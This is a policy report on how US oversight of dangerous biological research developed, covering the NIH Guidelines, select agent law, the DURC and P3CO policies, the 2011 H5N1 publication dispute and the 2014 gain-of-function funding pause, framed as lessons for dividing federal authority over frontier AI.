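# Lessons from US oversight of dual-use biology for federal authority over AI safety

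## How US oversight of dangerous biology was divided

No single law or agency governs dangerous biological research in the United States. A university laboratory that alters a virus may answer to the agency funding the work, a campus safety committee, a federal program that registers holders of certain pathogens, or no one. Which applies depends on the organism, what the experiment does to it and who funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this oversight as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance.

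The divided oversight of dangerous biology in the US developed over about fifty years, mostly through conditions that agencies attached to federal grants. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because several agencies have long shared oversight of biological research that is both useful and dangerous, and the federal government is now working out how to divide authority over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The comparison is imperfect because private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development, while most of the biology rules apply only where there is federal funding.

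### What the terms mean

*Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose results or products could also be used to cause harm. This definition covers much of microbiology. For example, a finding about how a germ escapes a vaccine helps both people designing the next vaccine and people who want to defeat it. Rules need a narrower category, and in 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, proposed *dual-use research of concern*, or DURC. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the board's definition. DURC is work that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply against public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The requirement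 that the misuse be direct is the main limit on the category.

*Gain-of-function research* is a broader and more confusing label. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applies the term in *High Risk Research* (2026) to any work in which scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Engineering bacteria to make insulin would qualify. The political fight is over a small part of the field, the experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Since 2017 federal reviewers have used the phrase *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen* for a pathogen made more transmissible or virulent, so that it could plausibly cause a pandemic. The vocabulary has never settled, and for the 2026 review GAO wrote its own definition of gain-of-function research "of concern", which includes experiments that remove a trait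 if the change could raise the risk of illness or death in humans.

Specialists disagree about the value of such work. GAO interviewed eight, whom it chose for range rather than as a representative sample. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven also said it can pose biosafety risks (accidental infection or release) and biosecurity risks (theft or deliberate misuse). None of the articles and reports GAO read identified an outbreak that had definitively come from this kind of research, though one of the eight experts said the COVID-19 pandemic had, "beyond a reasonable doubt."

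### Conditions, laws and advice

A *funding condition* binds an institution only because the institution takes federal money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, requires its grantees to follow safety guidelines for genetic engineering. NIH's current grants policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, lets the agency suspend or terminate the award of an organization that ignores the guidelines, or require the organization to get NIH's approval before projects go ahead. Ignoring the guidelines does not carry a prison sentence, and a company without a grant faces none of these penalties.

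A law applies to everyone, whoever funds their work. The clearest example in biology is the law on *select agents*, which are listed pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, that nobody in the country may hold without federal registration. Knowingly possessing one without registering it is a crime.

Funding conditions can reach research that the government does not fund. The NIH policy covers every project with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids at an organization that receives NIH support for such work, including projects that a company or a foundation pays for. One grant can therefore bring all of a university's genetic engineering under the guidelines. According to NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), an institution that breaches them can lose NIH money for its other recombinant DNA research as well as for the offending project.

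Unlike a regulator, an advisory board also cannot compel anyone to comply. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes a board of up to 25 voting members, with backgrounds ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement. Congress requires the board by statute, but its members only offer advice on questions the government asks them to consider. They cannot stop an experiment, fine a laboratory or hold back a paper. The officials who run the select agent program, by contrast, can enter a registered laboratory without warning and suspend its registration.

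Under any rule, somebody has to make the *coverage decision*, which is whether a given project falls under the rule. A project that nobody classes as covered never reaches the reviewers, however strict they are. This decision is easy to overlook because it comes before the review that people argue about.

### How the layers accumulated

The oldest part of this oversight began with concerns that scientists raised themselves. At a conference in 1973, researchers discussed whether recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different sources, might accidentally make a harmless organism infectious. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a panel. Johnson (1982) recounts what followed in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history for Congress. The panel called for a temporary halt to certain experiments, an advisory committee at NIH and an international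 meeting. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed matching the containment around each experiment to its supposed risk. NIH's new committee turned that idea into the NIH Guidelines, which the agency's director issued in June 1976.

At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, and they lacked the force of regulations, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) noted. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require their grantees to comply, and most companies complied voluntarily. Many people expected Congress to cover the rest. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* treated a federal law covering industry laboratories as imminent. By then Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had passed an ordinance with standards slightly stricter than NIH's.

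Congress never passed the proposed federal law. The bills of 1977 and 1978 ranged from a total moratorium to licenses for researchers and laboratories. Two cleared committee, but none reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the health secretary of their work, and Congress took no action on it. Johnson's account suggests that fading fear was one reason. By 1982 many believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, and NIH had loosened the guidelines several times. In 1981 it exempted research with the bacterial strain used in about 80 percent of studies. That same year two scientists proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, so oversight still depended on the funding condition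 rather than a statute.

The guidelines also require each institution they cover to keep a local *institutional biosafety committee*, which reviews experiments and checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. As NIH relaxed its rules, it left more to these committees. From January 1980, many researchers had to notify only their local committee and no longer sent NIH the details of their experiments. Each institution appoints the committee that reviews its own scientists. Since June 2025, it has had to post the minutes of the committee's meetings on a public website.

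Only one layer of oversight has the force of law, and Congress created it in response to terrorism. In 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing and after a man with white supremacist ties tried to obtain plague bacteria, Congress had the health department regulate transfers of listed agents between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to possession and use, and gave the agriculture department parallel powers over agents that threaten animals and plants. These laws govern who holds an organism and how they store and handle it. They do not regulate the publication of results, and they require advance review only for certain types of experiment.

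That left open what scientists did with an organism and what they made public. A National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink took up the question in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report. On its recommendation, the government established the NSABB in 2005. The board was originally meant to draw up criteria and guidelines, give guidance on specific experiments that raised new problems, and advise on how local biosafety committees should refer hard cases upward. Local committees would have screened research first, with a national board behind them. In April 2012 the government rewrote the board's charter and removed its power to review specific experiments, and by 2016 much of its remaining work was to be done "as requested." The Fink committee had also warned that oversight in the United States alone would give little protection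 unless other countries adopted it. In 2017, the National Academies found that nobody had built the international effort the committee wanted.

The DURC policies came next, after a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The 2012 policy set out how federal agencies should screen the research they fund, and the 2014 policy gave matching duties to the institutions that receive the money, each of which had to set up an "Institutional Review Entity." Under both policies, a project needed review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it to resist a vaccine. A list is quick to apply, but this one included no coronaviruses, so an experiment that made a coronavirus spread more easily was not covered.

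The last layer of oversight before the recent changes was the 2017 Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) recommended that agencies review work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it, and the health department adopted a procedure for doing so. The framework had no list of organisms, so officials had to judge what an experiment was likely to produce.

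The table shows the instruments as they stood in 2017, before the government began replacing the DURC and P3CO rules in 2024. It draws mainly on accounts by the National Academies, GAO and NIH.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Who makes the coverage decision | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines (1976) | NIH guidance, with force through grant terms | Institutions with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research, in all such work | The researcher and the local biosafety committee, under NIH's definitions | Suspension or loss of NIH funding; NIH approval before projects start |
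| Select agent rules (1996, wider from 2002) | Statutes and regulations | Anyone who holds, uses or transfers a listed agent | The health and agriculture departments, by writing the list | Loss of registration; civil penalties of up to $250,000 (individuals) or $500,000 (entities) per violation; up to five years in prison |
| NSABB (2005) | Statute and charter, advisory only | Nobody | The officials who ask for advice | None |
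| DURC policy for agencies (2012) | Executive-branch policy | Federal agencies that fund life-science research and, through them, their grantees | The funding agency, after the researcher's first assessment | Refusal or termination of funding; classification as a term of funding |
| DURC policy for institutions (2014) | Executive-branch policy, with force through funding | Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research | The researcher, then the institution's own review entity | Possible loss of federal funding |
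| P3CO framework (2017) | White House guidance and a health department procedure | Applicants for health department funding | The funding agency, which refers proposals to department reviewers | Refusal of funding, or extra conditions on it |

Only the select agent rules apply to a laboratory that takes no federal money. In the rest of the system, apart from the advisory board, the first decision about whether work is covered falls to the scientist, the scientist's employer or the agency considering the grant, all of whom have an interest in the work going ahead.

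### GAO and the uncounted laboratories

After the anthrax letters, federal spending on biodefense research led to the construction of many more high-containment laboratories. US guidance sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for agents that may spread through the air and cause serious or lethal infection, and level 4 is for exotic and often untreatable ones such as Ebola virus. All 12 federal agencies questioned for GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) said that they did not have the mission to track all the country's laboratories at these two levels and did not know how many there were.

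The closest thing to a count came from select agent registrations. The health department's side of the program had 415 registered level 3 laboratories in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. Over the same period, its number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28 and its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. Some of the growth may be existing laboratories registering for the first time, since full registration had become compulsory only in late 2003. The counts are also imprecise because each institution decided for itself whether a suite of rooms was one laboratory or several. More worryingly, a laboratory that worked only with West Nile virus or hantavirus did not have to register, because neither was a select agent, even though both call for level 3 practices. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could carry a small sample of a select agent to such a laboratory and grow it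 there.

It was hard to tell who was responsible, partly because the same agencies had several roles. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran its own high-containment laboratories, funded work in state laboratories, and regulated select agents at all laboratories, including its own. In October 2017, The Scientist reported that GAO had found that the select agent program lacked independent oversight and fell short of GAO's standards for effective oversight. In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and wait for its consent or license before starting certain kinds of work, including any with genetically modified human pathogens.

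GAO proposed a more modest remedy than the British one. In 2009 it recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single entity to evaluate periodically how many laboratories the country needed, how many it had, their combined risk and what kind of oversight they required. The entity would also develop national standards for building and running them. GAO did not ask for a new regulator with powers to punish, but The Scientist reported at the time that some scientists still worried about where more oversight would lead.

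The White House did not comment on the draft. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that a representative of the national security staff later replied that spending resources on a single entity was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security." When GAO asked for the criteria behind that judgment, the staff did not explain and referred the auditors to OSTP. Officials there thought a government-wide evaluation of laboratories was too broad and cumbersome. GAO then gave OSTP a narrower recommendation, to periodically assess biodefense research needs and to examine whether national standards were necessary, and OSTP accepted it.

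OSTP still disputed that the number of laboratories had grown, or that growth had raised the overall risk. GAO answered the first point by citing registrations, which had reached 1,495 by 2010, and the second by citing probability theory. If *n* laboratories operate independently and each has a chance *p* of an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* were one in a thousand, the yearly chance would be about 34 percent with 415 laboratories and about 74 percent with 1,362. GAO made no claim about the real size of *p*. OSTP could have been right if safer new laboratories were replacing riskier old ones, but nobody could check this without a count of the laboratories.

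GAO now lists the 2009 recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented." It repeated the call in 2023, expressly including privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens, but nobody had acted on it by December 2025. Yet federal departments had by then carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made to them over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research, GAO reported in 2026. Many of the 58, including a set from 2016, asked a particular department to revise its own policies. The call for a single entity was different because no department already had the job and the White House did not want to assign it.

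### What the National Academies found in 2017

While GAO looked mostly at buildings, the 2017 National Academies committee looked at information, particularly how the country manages the spread of research findings that could help someone do harm. The committee offered only findings because its charge did not include recommendations. It said that the United States had a solid safety record in biological research, but that knowledge of accidents and security lapses was incomplete without a comprehensive reporting system.

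The National Academies called the rules "fragmented." The DURC policies covered only some life scientists, because they excluded anyone at an institution without federal funding, whether in industry, in amateur laboratories or abroad. Institutions that broke the policies might lose federal funding, but its committee could not tell whether they would face any other sanction. The committee also found that the definition of DURC missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing, and that it may have constrained some work on listed pathogens more than security required.

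Timing was another weakness. The committee judged that intervening early, when a funder can still refuse or reshape a project, is likely to work better than intervening when a paper is ready to publish. By then the government has few tools. A 1985 presidential directive holds that basic research should stay open as far as possible, with classification as the means of control where national security requires it. If the government did not fund the work, the First Amendment strongly limits its power to stop scientists from communicating the results. The 2012 policy let agencies request voluntary redactions, but by June 2017 no department had reported using one. That could mean that dangerous manuscripts were rare or that the screening seldom found them.

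The committee also found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity, which matters because the researcher often makes the first assessment. Institutions had no regular way to compare how they handled difficult cases, something the old recombinant DNA committee had provided. Journal editors with a worrying manuscript had no systematic process for getting advice from government experts. The NSABB, the obvious place to ask, could advise on publication only in narrowly defined circumstances and had no legal authority to restrict anything.

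## The 2011 bird flu papers and an advisory board without power

The limits of the NSABB became obvious in late 2011, when federal officials asked it what to do about two unpublished papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those with known infections had died. It did not pass easily from person to person, and nobody was sure it ever could. Separate teams led by Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research.

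The US government paid for both studies through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both were subcontracts under a NIAID award to a flu research center at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York. A funding condition could therefore have applied even to the laboratory in Rotterdam, but none existed. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. In June 2007, the NSABB had proposed a framework for reviewing dual-use research, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

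Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, argued in *H5N1* that someone should have flagged the studies long before the results were ready for publication. She thought they were clearly among the kinds of experiment that the Fink report and the board's own 2007 proposal had singled out for scrutiny.

### From submission to publication

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. In October he submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. By Ehrlich's account, the manuscripts reached the White House national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department, and the department asked the NSABB for advice. The board deliberated in private.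 Ehrlich writes that the secrecy led to leaks and false reports, which members could not correct without breaking confidentiality.

On December 20, 2011, NIH announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department accepted this and passed it to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations," in the words of an NIH press statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government also said it was working on a way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them. In a joint article the next month, the board's members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

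The plan to share the details privately soon met objections. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some of whom were directly involved in the work or knew about it. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. The methods were not new, so some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. No one could quickly build a system that would send the details to laboratories around the world and also keep them confidential.

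Both authors then revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. Its members questioned the authors and considered unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, along with classified security information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the board voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, according to a timeline by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

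### Why late advice has so few options

Neither the board nor the officials it advised could order a change to a manuscript. The National Academies report that Collins, on the advice of lawyers, told the board it had no authority to redact the papers. Officials probably could not have classified the work either. It was university flu research, and one of the authors had already described it at a conference. A 2009 executive order lets the government classify information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, but not basic research without a clear connection to national security. The only exceptions for other people's information concern nuclear weapons and patent applications.

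Even if both journals had agreed to cut the details, someone would have had to hold them and decide who could see them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was both able and willing to do this, given that one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one journal was international. A federal office that held the details might also have had to release them, because the public can request unclassified government information unless a specific exemption applies.

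By the time the NSABB saw the papers, the altered viruses were already in laboratory freezers and flu researchers knew such viruses were possible. The board could only advise on what the journals printed. In March 2012 it wrote that dual-use problems should be managed early in the research, and the National Academies reached the same conclusion in 2017.

Ehrlich also saw a conflict of interest, because NIAID had funded the studies and its director sat on the board as a non-voting member. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings, and limit a funding agency's role in discussions of its own projects. Her proposal left open whether the commission's guidance should bind the agencies and who would enforce it. By then the government had instead narrowed the board's charter.

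### Should the journals have published everything?

In January 2012, the board's members explained why they wanted experimental details withheld. They feared that the details could help a person, group or government build a flu virus that might kill more people than the 1918 pandemic. They thought the public would benefit mainly from knowing that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the journals could report this without the details.

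In March the majority gave three main arguments for publication. The first was that the data did not offer an immediate route to misuse, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The second was that the findings could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose strains for vaccines. The third was that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be holding back useful results. Preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing virus samples, and the strains in these studies came from Indonesia and Vietnam.

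The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what the revised Fouchier paper showed. They thought the altered viruses spread between ferrets through the air and appeared as harmful as the original strain, so the paper was "immediately and directly enabling." They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and surveillance at the time was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

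Later evidence supports the majority on one of these points. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013) reported that some of the laboratory mutations had turned up in wild H5N1 viruses by January 2013, so the results had some relevance to nature. That does not show that surveillance teams could have used the results in time.

The board's reasons for changing its mind are less clear. Its report cites the clarifications and new information, while the National Academies add that the government had no power to withhold the details. The majority did not think openness was always right. It urged the government to build a system for controlled access quickly, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that nobody should distribute widely. This suggests that the majority supported full publication partly because there was no workable alternative.

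### The scientists' moratorium

While officials debated, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in a letter on January 20, 2012. It covered research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with live viruses already able to spread between ferrets. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the work and to let governments review their policies. Fouchier also acknowledged a worry that the government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Adolfo García-Sastre, who led the Mount Sinai center through which both studies were funded, helped to start the letter.

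The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more scientist declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They argued that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close, and that the benefits of the research outweighed the risks because such a virus might arise naturally. They said scientists with approval from their governments and institutions could restart, but those in countries that had not yet decided on conditions should wait. At that point, the wait applied to research in the United States and US-funded projects abroad.

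These terms divided the work in Fouchier's own laboratory by funding source. He said the part of his H5N1 work without NIH funding would resume within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Asked why the group had not waited for the largest funder in the field, Fouchier replied, "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?" The pause was never a government rule, though NIH had said in January 2012 that federal agencies would abide by it. A year later, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, told Science News that "the government doesn't have a moratorium."

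A voluntary pause was easier to keep because so few groups did this work. Fauci put the number at four or five when the pause began. But the scientists under scrutiny also decided what the pause covered and when it ended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end it "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature*, which had published one of the two papers, also regretted the lack of independent analysis. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, supported the research and trusted both lead scientists, but he warned that "all we have to do is be wrong once" and worried that less careful laboratories would now repeat the work.

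### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government had a legal power that the American officials lacked. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to a foreign journal as an export of sensitive technology, which required a license under European export-control law. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier resisted at first and then applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April 2012.

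Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar studies would need a permit too, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the requirement was valid. The reason was that the medical center already had its license and so had no case to bring, according to slides from a Geneva meeting that year published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

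The two governments reached the same result, and Fouchier's paper was published in full. But a Dutch official could have refused permission, backed by criminal penalties, regardless of who had funded the research. The Dutch power applied only after the experiment was over, so it did not reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. Many scientists also saw it as censorship.

American export controls can also apply to scientific information, but only when it goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. The National Academies note that information cut from a paper may become subject to these controls, so researchers could need a license before sharing it with a colleague from abroad. Needing a license would have made it even harder to privately share research meant to help countries prepare for a pandemic.

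### A list of 15 agents and seven effects

On March 29, 2012, while the NSABB was still discussing the revised papers, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Epstein describes it as a revival of the board's 2007 proposal, not a direct response to the H5N1 dispute. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), directed agencies to review all the unclassified life-science research they conducted or funded, including new proposals, for projects that met two tests.

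The first test was a list of 15 agents and toxins, all of them already select agents. It covered highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus; the Ebola and Marburg viruses; two forms of smallpox virus; the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis; botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it; and the viruses behind two livestock diseases, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. The second test was whether the work produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects:

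- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason
- helping the agent to resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that no longer exists in nature

Agencies then had to judge which of these projects were "of concern." The policy defined the term more narrowly than the NSABB had, by requiring a significant threat with broad potential consequences. For each such project, the agency would work out a plan to reduce the risk with the researcher or institution, with redaction, classification or loss of funding as last resorts. Agencies had 60 days to count the projects that met the two tests and 90 days to report how many were of concern.

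Epstein concludes that this policy would have caught both H5N1 studies at the proposal stage, since the virus was on the list and greater transmissibility was one of the effects the policy covered. But a list covers only the dangers its writers anticipated. This one left out seasonal flu as well as coronaviruses, so an experiment to make a seasonal strain deadlier needed no review under the policy. Epstein adds that the policy did too little about the problem that had prompted the debate, because it held work that might start a pandemic to the same standard as work with much smaller risks.

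The health department addressed that last problem in February 2013 with a separate framework for funding certain H5N1 experiments. A proposal to make the virus spread between mammals through the air had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could arise through natural evolution and that there was no safer way to answer the question. Reviewers above the funding agency had to approve the proposal, which partly met Ehrlich's objection about conflicts of interest. But the framework covered only one strain of flu. Within weeks, Chinese health authorities were reporting deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, which raised the same fear of a more transmissible form. The department did not add H7N9 to the framework until August 2013.

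## The 2014 funding pause and why it was lifted in 2017

The health department's 2013 framework covered two strains of bird flu and did not settle the larger argument about gain-of-function research. A series of accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived that argument. None involved a gain-of-function experiment, as the NSABB (2016) acknowledged in its May 2016 meeting summary, but they led to a funding pause that lasted more than three years.

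### The accidents of 2014

On June 5, 2014, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax, for analysis in a mass spectrometer. The scientist worked at biosafety level 3, according to the *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014), but the work unintentionally released possibly live anthrax on the agency's campus. The CDC at first considered about 80 people at risk but later judged it very unlikely that any had been exposed, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. CDC director Tom Frieden said the experiment should not have used anthrax.

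While the CDC was finishing its report on the anthrax accident, it learned of a second one. Earlier that year, its flu laboratory had contaminated a culture of a mild bird flu, H9N2, with the deadly H5N1 and shipped it to an agriculture department laboratory. A worker there noticed on May 23 that the virus was not behaving like a mild strain. Frieden heard about it about six weeks later, 48 hours before he told reporters, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*. Both laboratories had handled the sample under strict containment, and health officials said the public was in no danger.

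In the third incident, in July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. By international agreement, only two laboratories may hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia.

Frieden stopped all transfers of biological samples into or out of CDC laboratories until an investigation was complete. CIDRAP's *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays* recorded that the agency later created a director of laboratory safety as a single point of accountability and set up a group of outside advisers.

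These accidents gave critics of gain-of-function research an argument they had lacked in 2012. If one of the country's best-equipped laboratories could mistakenly send H5N1 to another, it could do the same with a strain altered to spread between people. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had calculated that an infected laboratory worker was more likely to start a pandemic than most people recognized. In July 2014 he and other scientists, who called themselves the Cambridge Working Group, called for curtailing experiments to create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits.

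Official documents attribute the pause to the accidents and do not mention the campaign. But the accidents alone cannot explain why the government stopped flu and coronavirus experiments but not anthrax research. The dispute that began with the Fouchier and Kawaoka papers had already determined which research people would scrutinize next.

### What the government paused and what it only requested

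On October 17, 2014, the White House and the health department (HHS) announced the pause, which surprised many researchers. Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Testing of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to enhance a virus.

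Unlike the 2012 list of agents, this definition covered coronaviruses and seasonal flu. It left out computer modeling and work with isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

The pause did not bind everyone doing such work. According to HHS's November 2014 list of frequently asked questions, officials had stopped the relevant work under federal contracts, but the pause was voluntary for work already under way on grants. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) withheld "continuation" funding as well as new awards, so a grantee who carried on would eventually run out of money. Laboratories without federal funding were only asked to join the pause.

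The head of a funding agency could exempt research by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The agency considered unclear cases one at a time.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether it did. Some letters went too far. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the NSABB that hers ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu. HHS's published answers said that surveillance should continue.

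The first exemptions came within two months. Several groups had been adapting the MERS virus to sicken mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines. At a National Academies symposium in December 2014, coronavirus researchers argued that the changes made the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. Their argument persuaded Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments. The day after the meeting, NIH told some of the researchers that they could resume, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). The researchers had argued that their experiments did not pose the danger the pause was meant to address, but the written test for an exemption was urgency. Defining the paused research more narrowly in October might have made these exemptions unnecessary.

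NIH director Francis Collins told reporters in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects in all, 10 of which NIH had funded through exemptions. He called the other 11 "probably obsolete," according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

These totals exclude scientists who stopped work without being told to. Gryphon Scientific analyst Ryan Ritterson, whose consultancy assessed the research for NIH, told the NSABB in 2016 that many researchers had halted work because they feared the pause might cover it and could not find out whether it did. He asked the board to recommend contacts who could tell them.

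### The Gryphon assessment

The government planned to finish in under a year, with six months for the NSABB and the National Academies to deliberate and three to write a policy. The risk assessment alone took most of that time. The NSABB issued a framework for the assessment in May 2015. Gryphon, which had won the $1.1 million contract in March, delivered a 1,001-page assessment dated December 8, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

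Gryphon's task was to compare altered viruses with their natural ("wild type") counterparts. For accidents, its model multiplied three quantities:

risk = (chance of an infection outside containment) × (chance that the outbreak escapes local control) × (consequences of a global outbreak)

The analysts estimated the first term by tracing each chain of failures that could let a virus out, such as a spill followed by a torn glove. They estimated the other two by simulating how outbreaks grow and how public health measures slow them. They interviewed laboratory staff to fill gaps in the literature, and ran the model many times with varying inputs to get a range for each estimate.

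Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the NSABB in January 2016, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The table gives his estimates of how likely each kind of virus is to cause a laboratory infection, relative to seasonal flu. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulations.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of a laboratory infection | Range |
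|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 (by definition) | – |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Avian flu | 3 | 0.43 (mostly infections of wild birds) | 0.21–0.90 |
| SARS coronavirus | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS coronavirus | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

Seasonal flu ranks highest in risk partly because laboratories handle it under weaker containment. Casagrande suggested that handling altered seasonal strains at biosafety level 3 might cancel out the added risk, mostly because workers at that level wear respiratory protection.

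Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. A flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would pose less risk than the natural 1918 virus. For avian flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that raised the risk. More transmissible coronaviruses would be more dangerous than natural ones, though no worse than the 1918 flu, and researchers then had no animal model in which to attempt the change.

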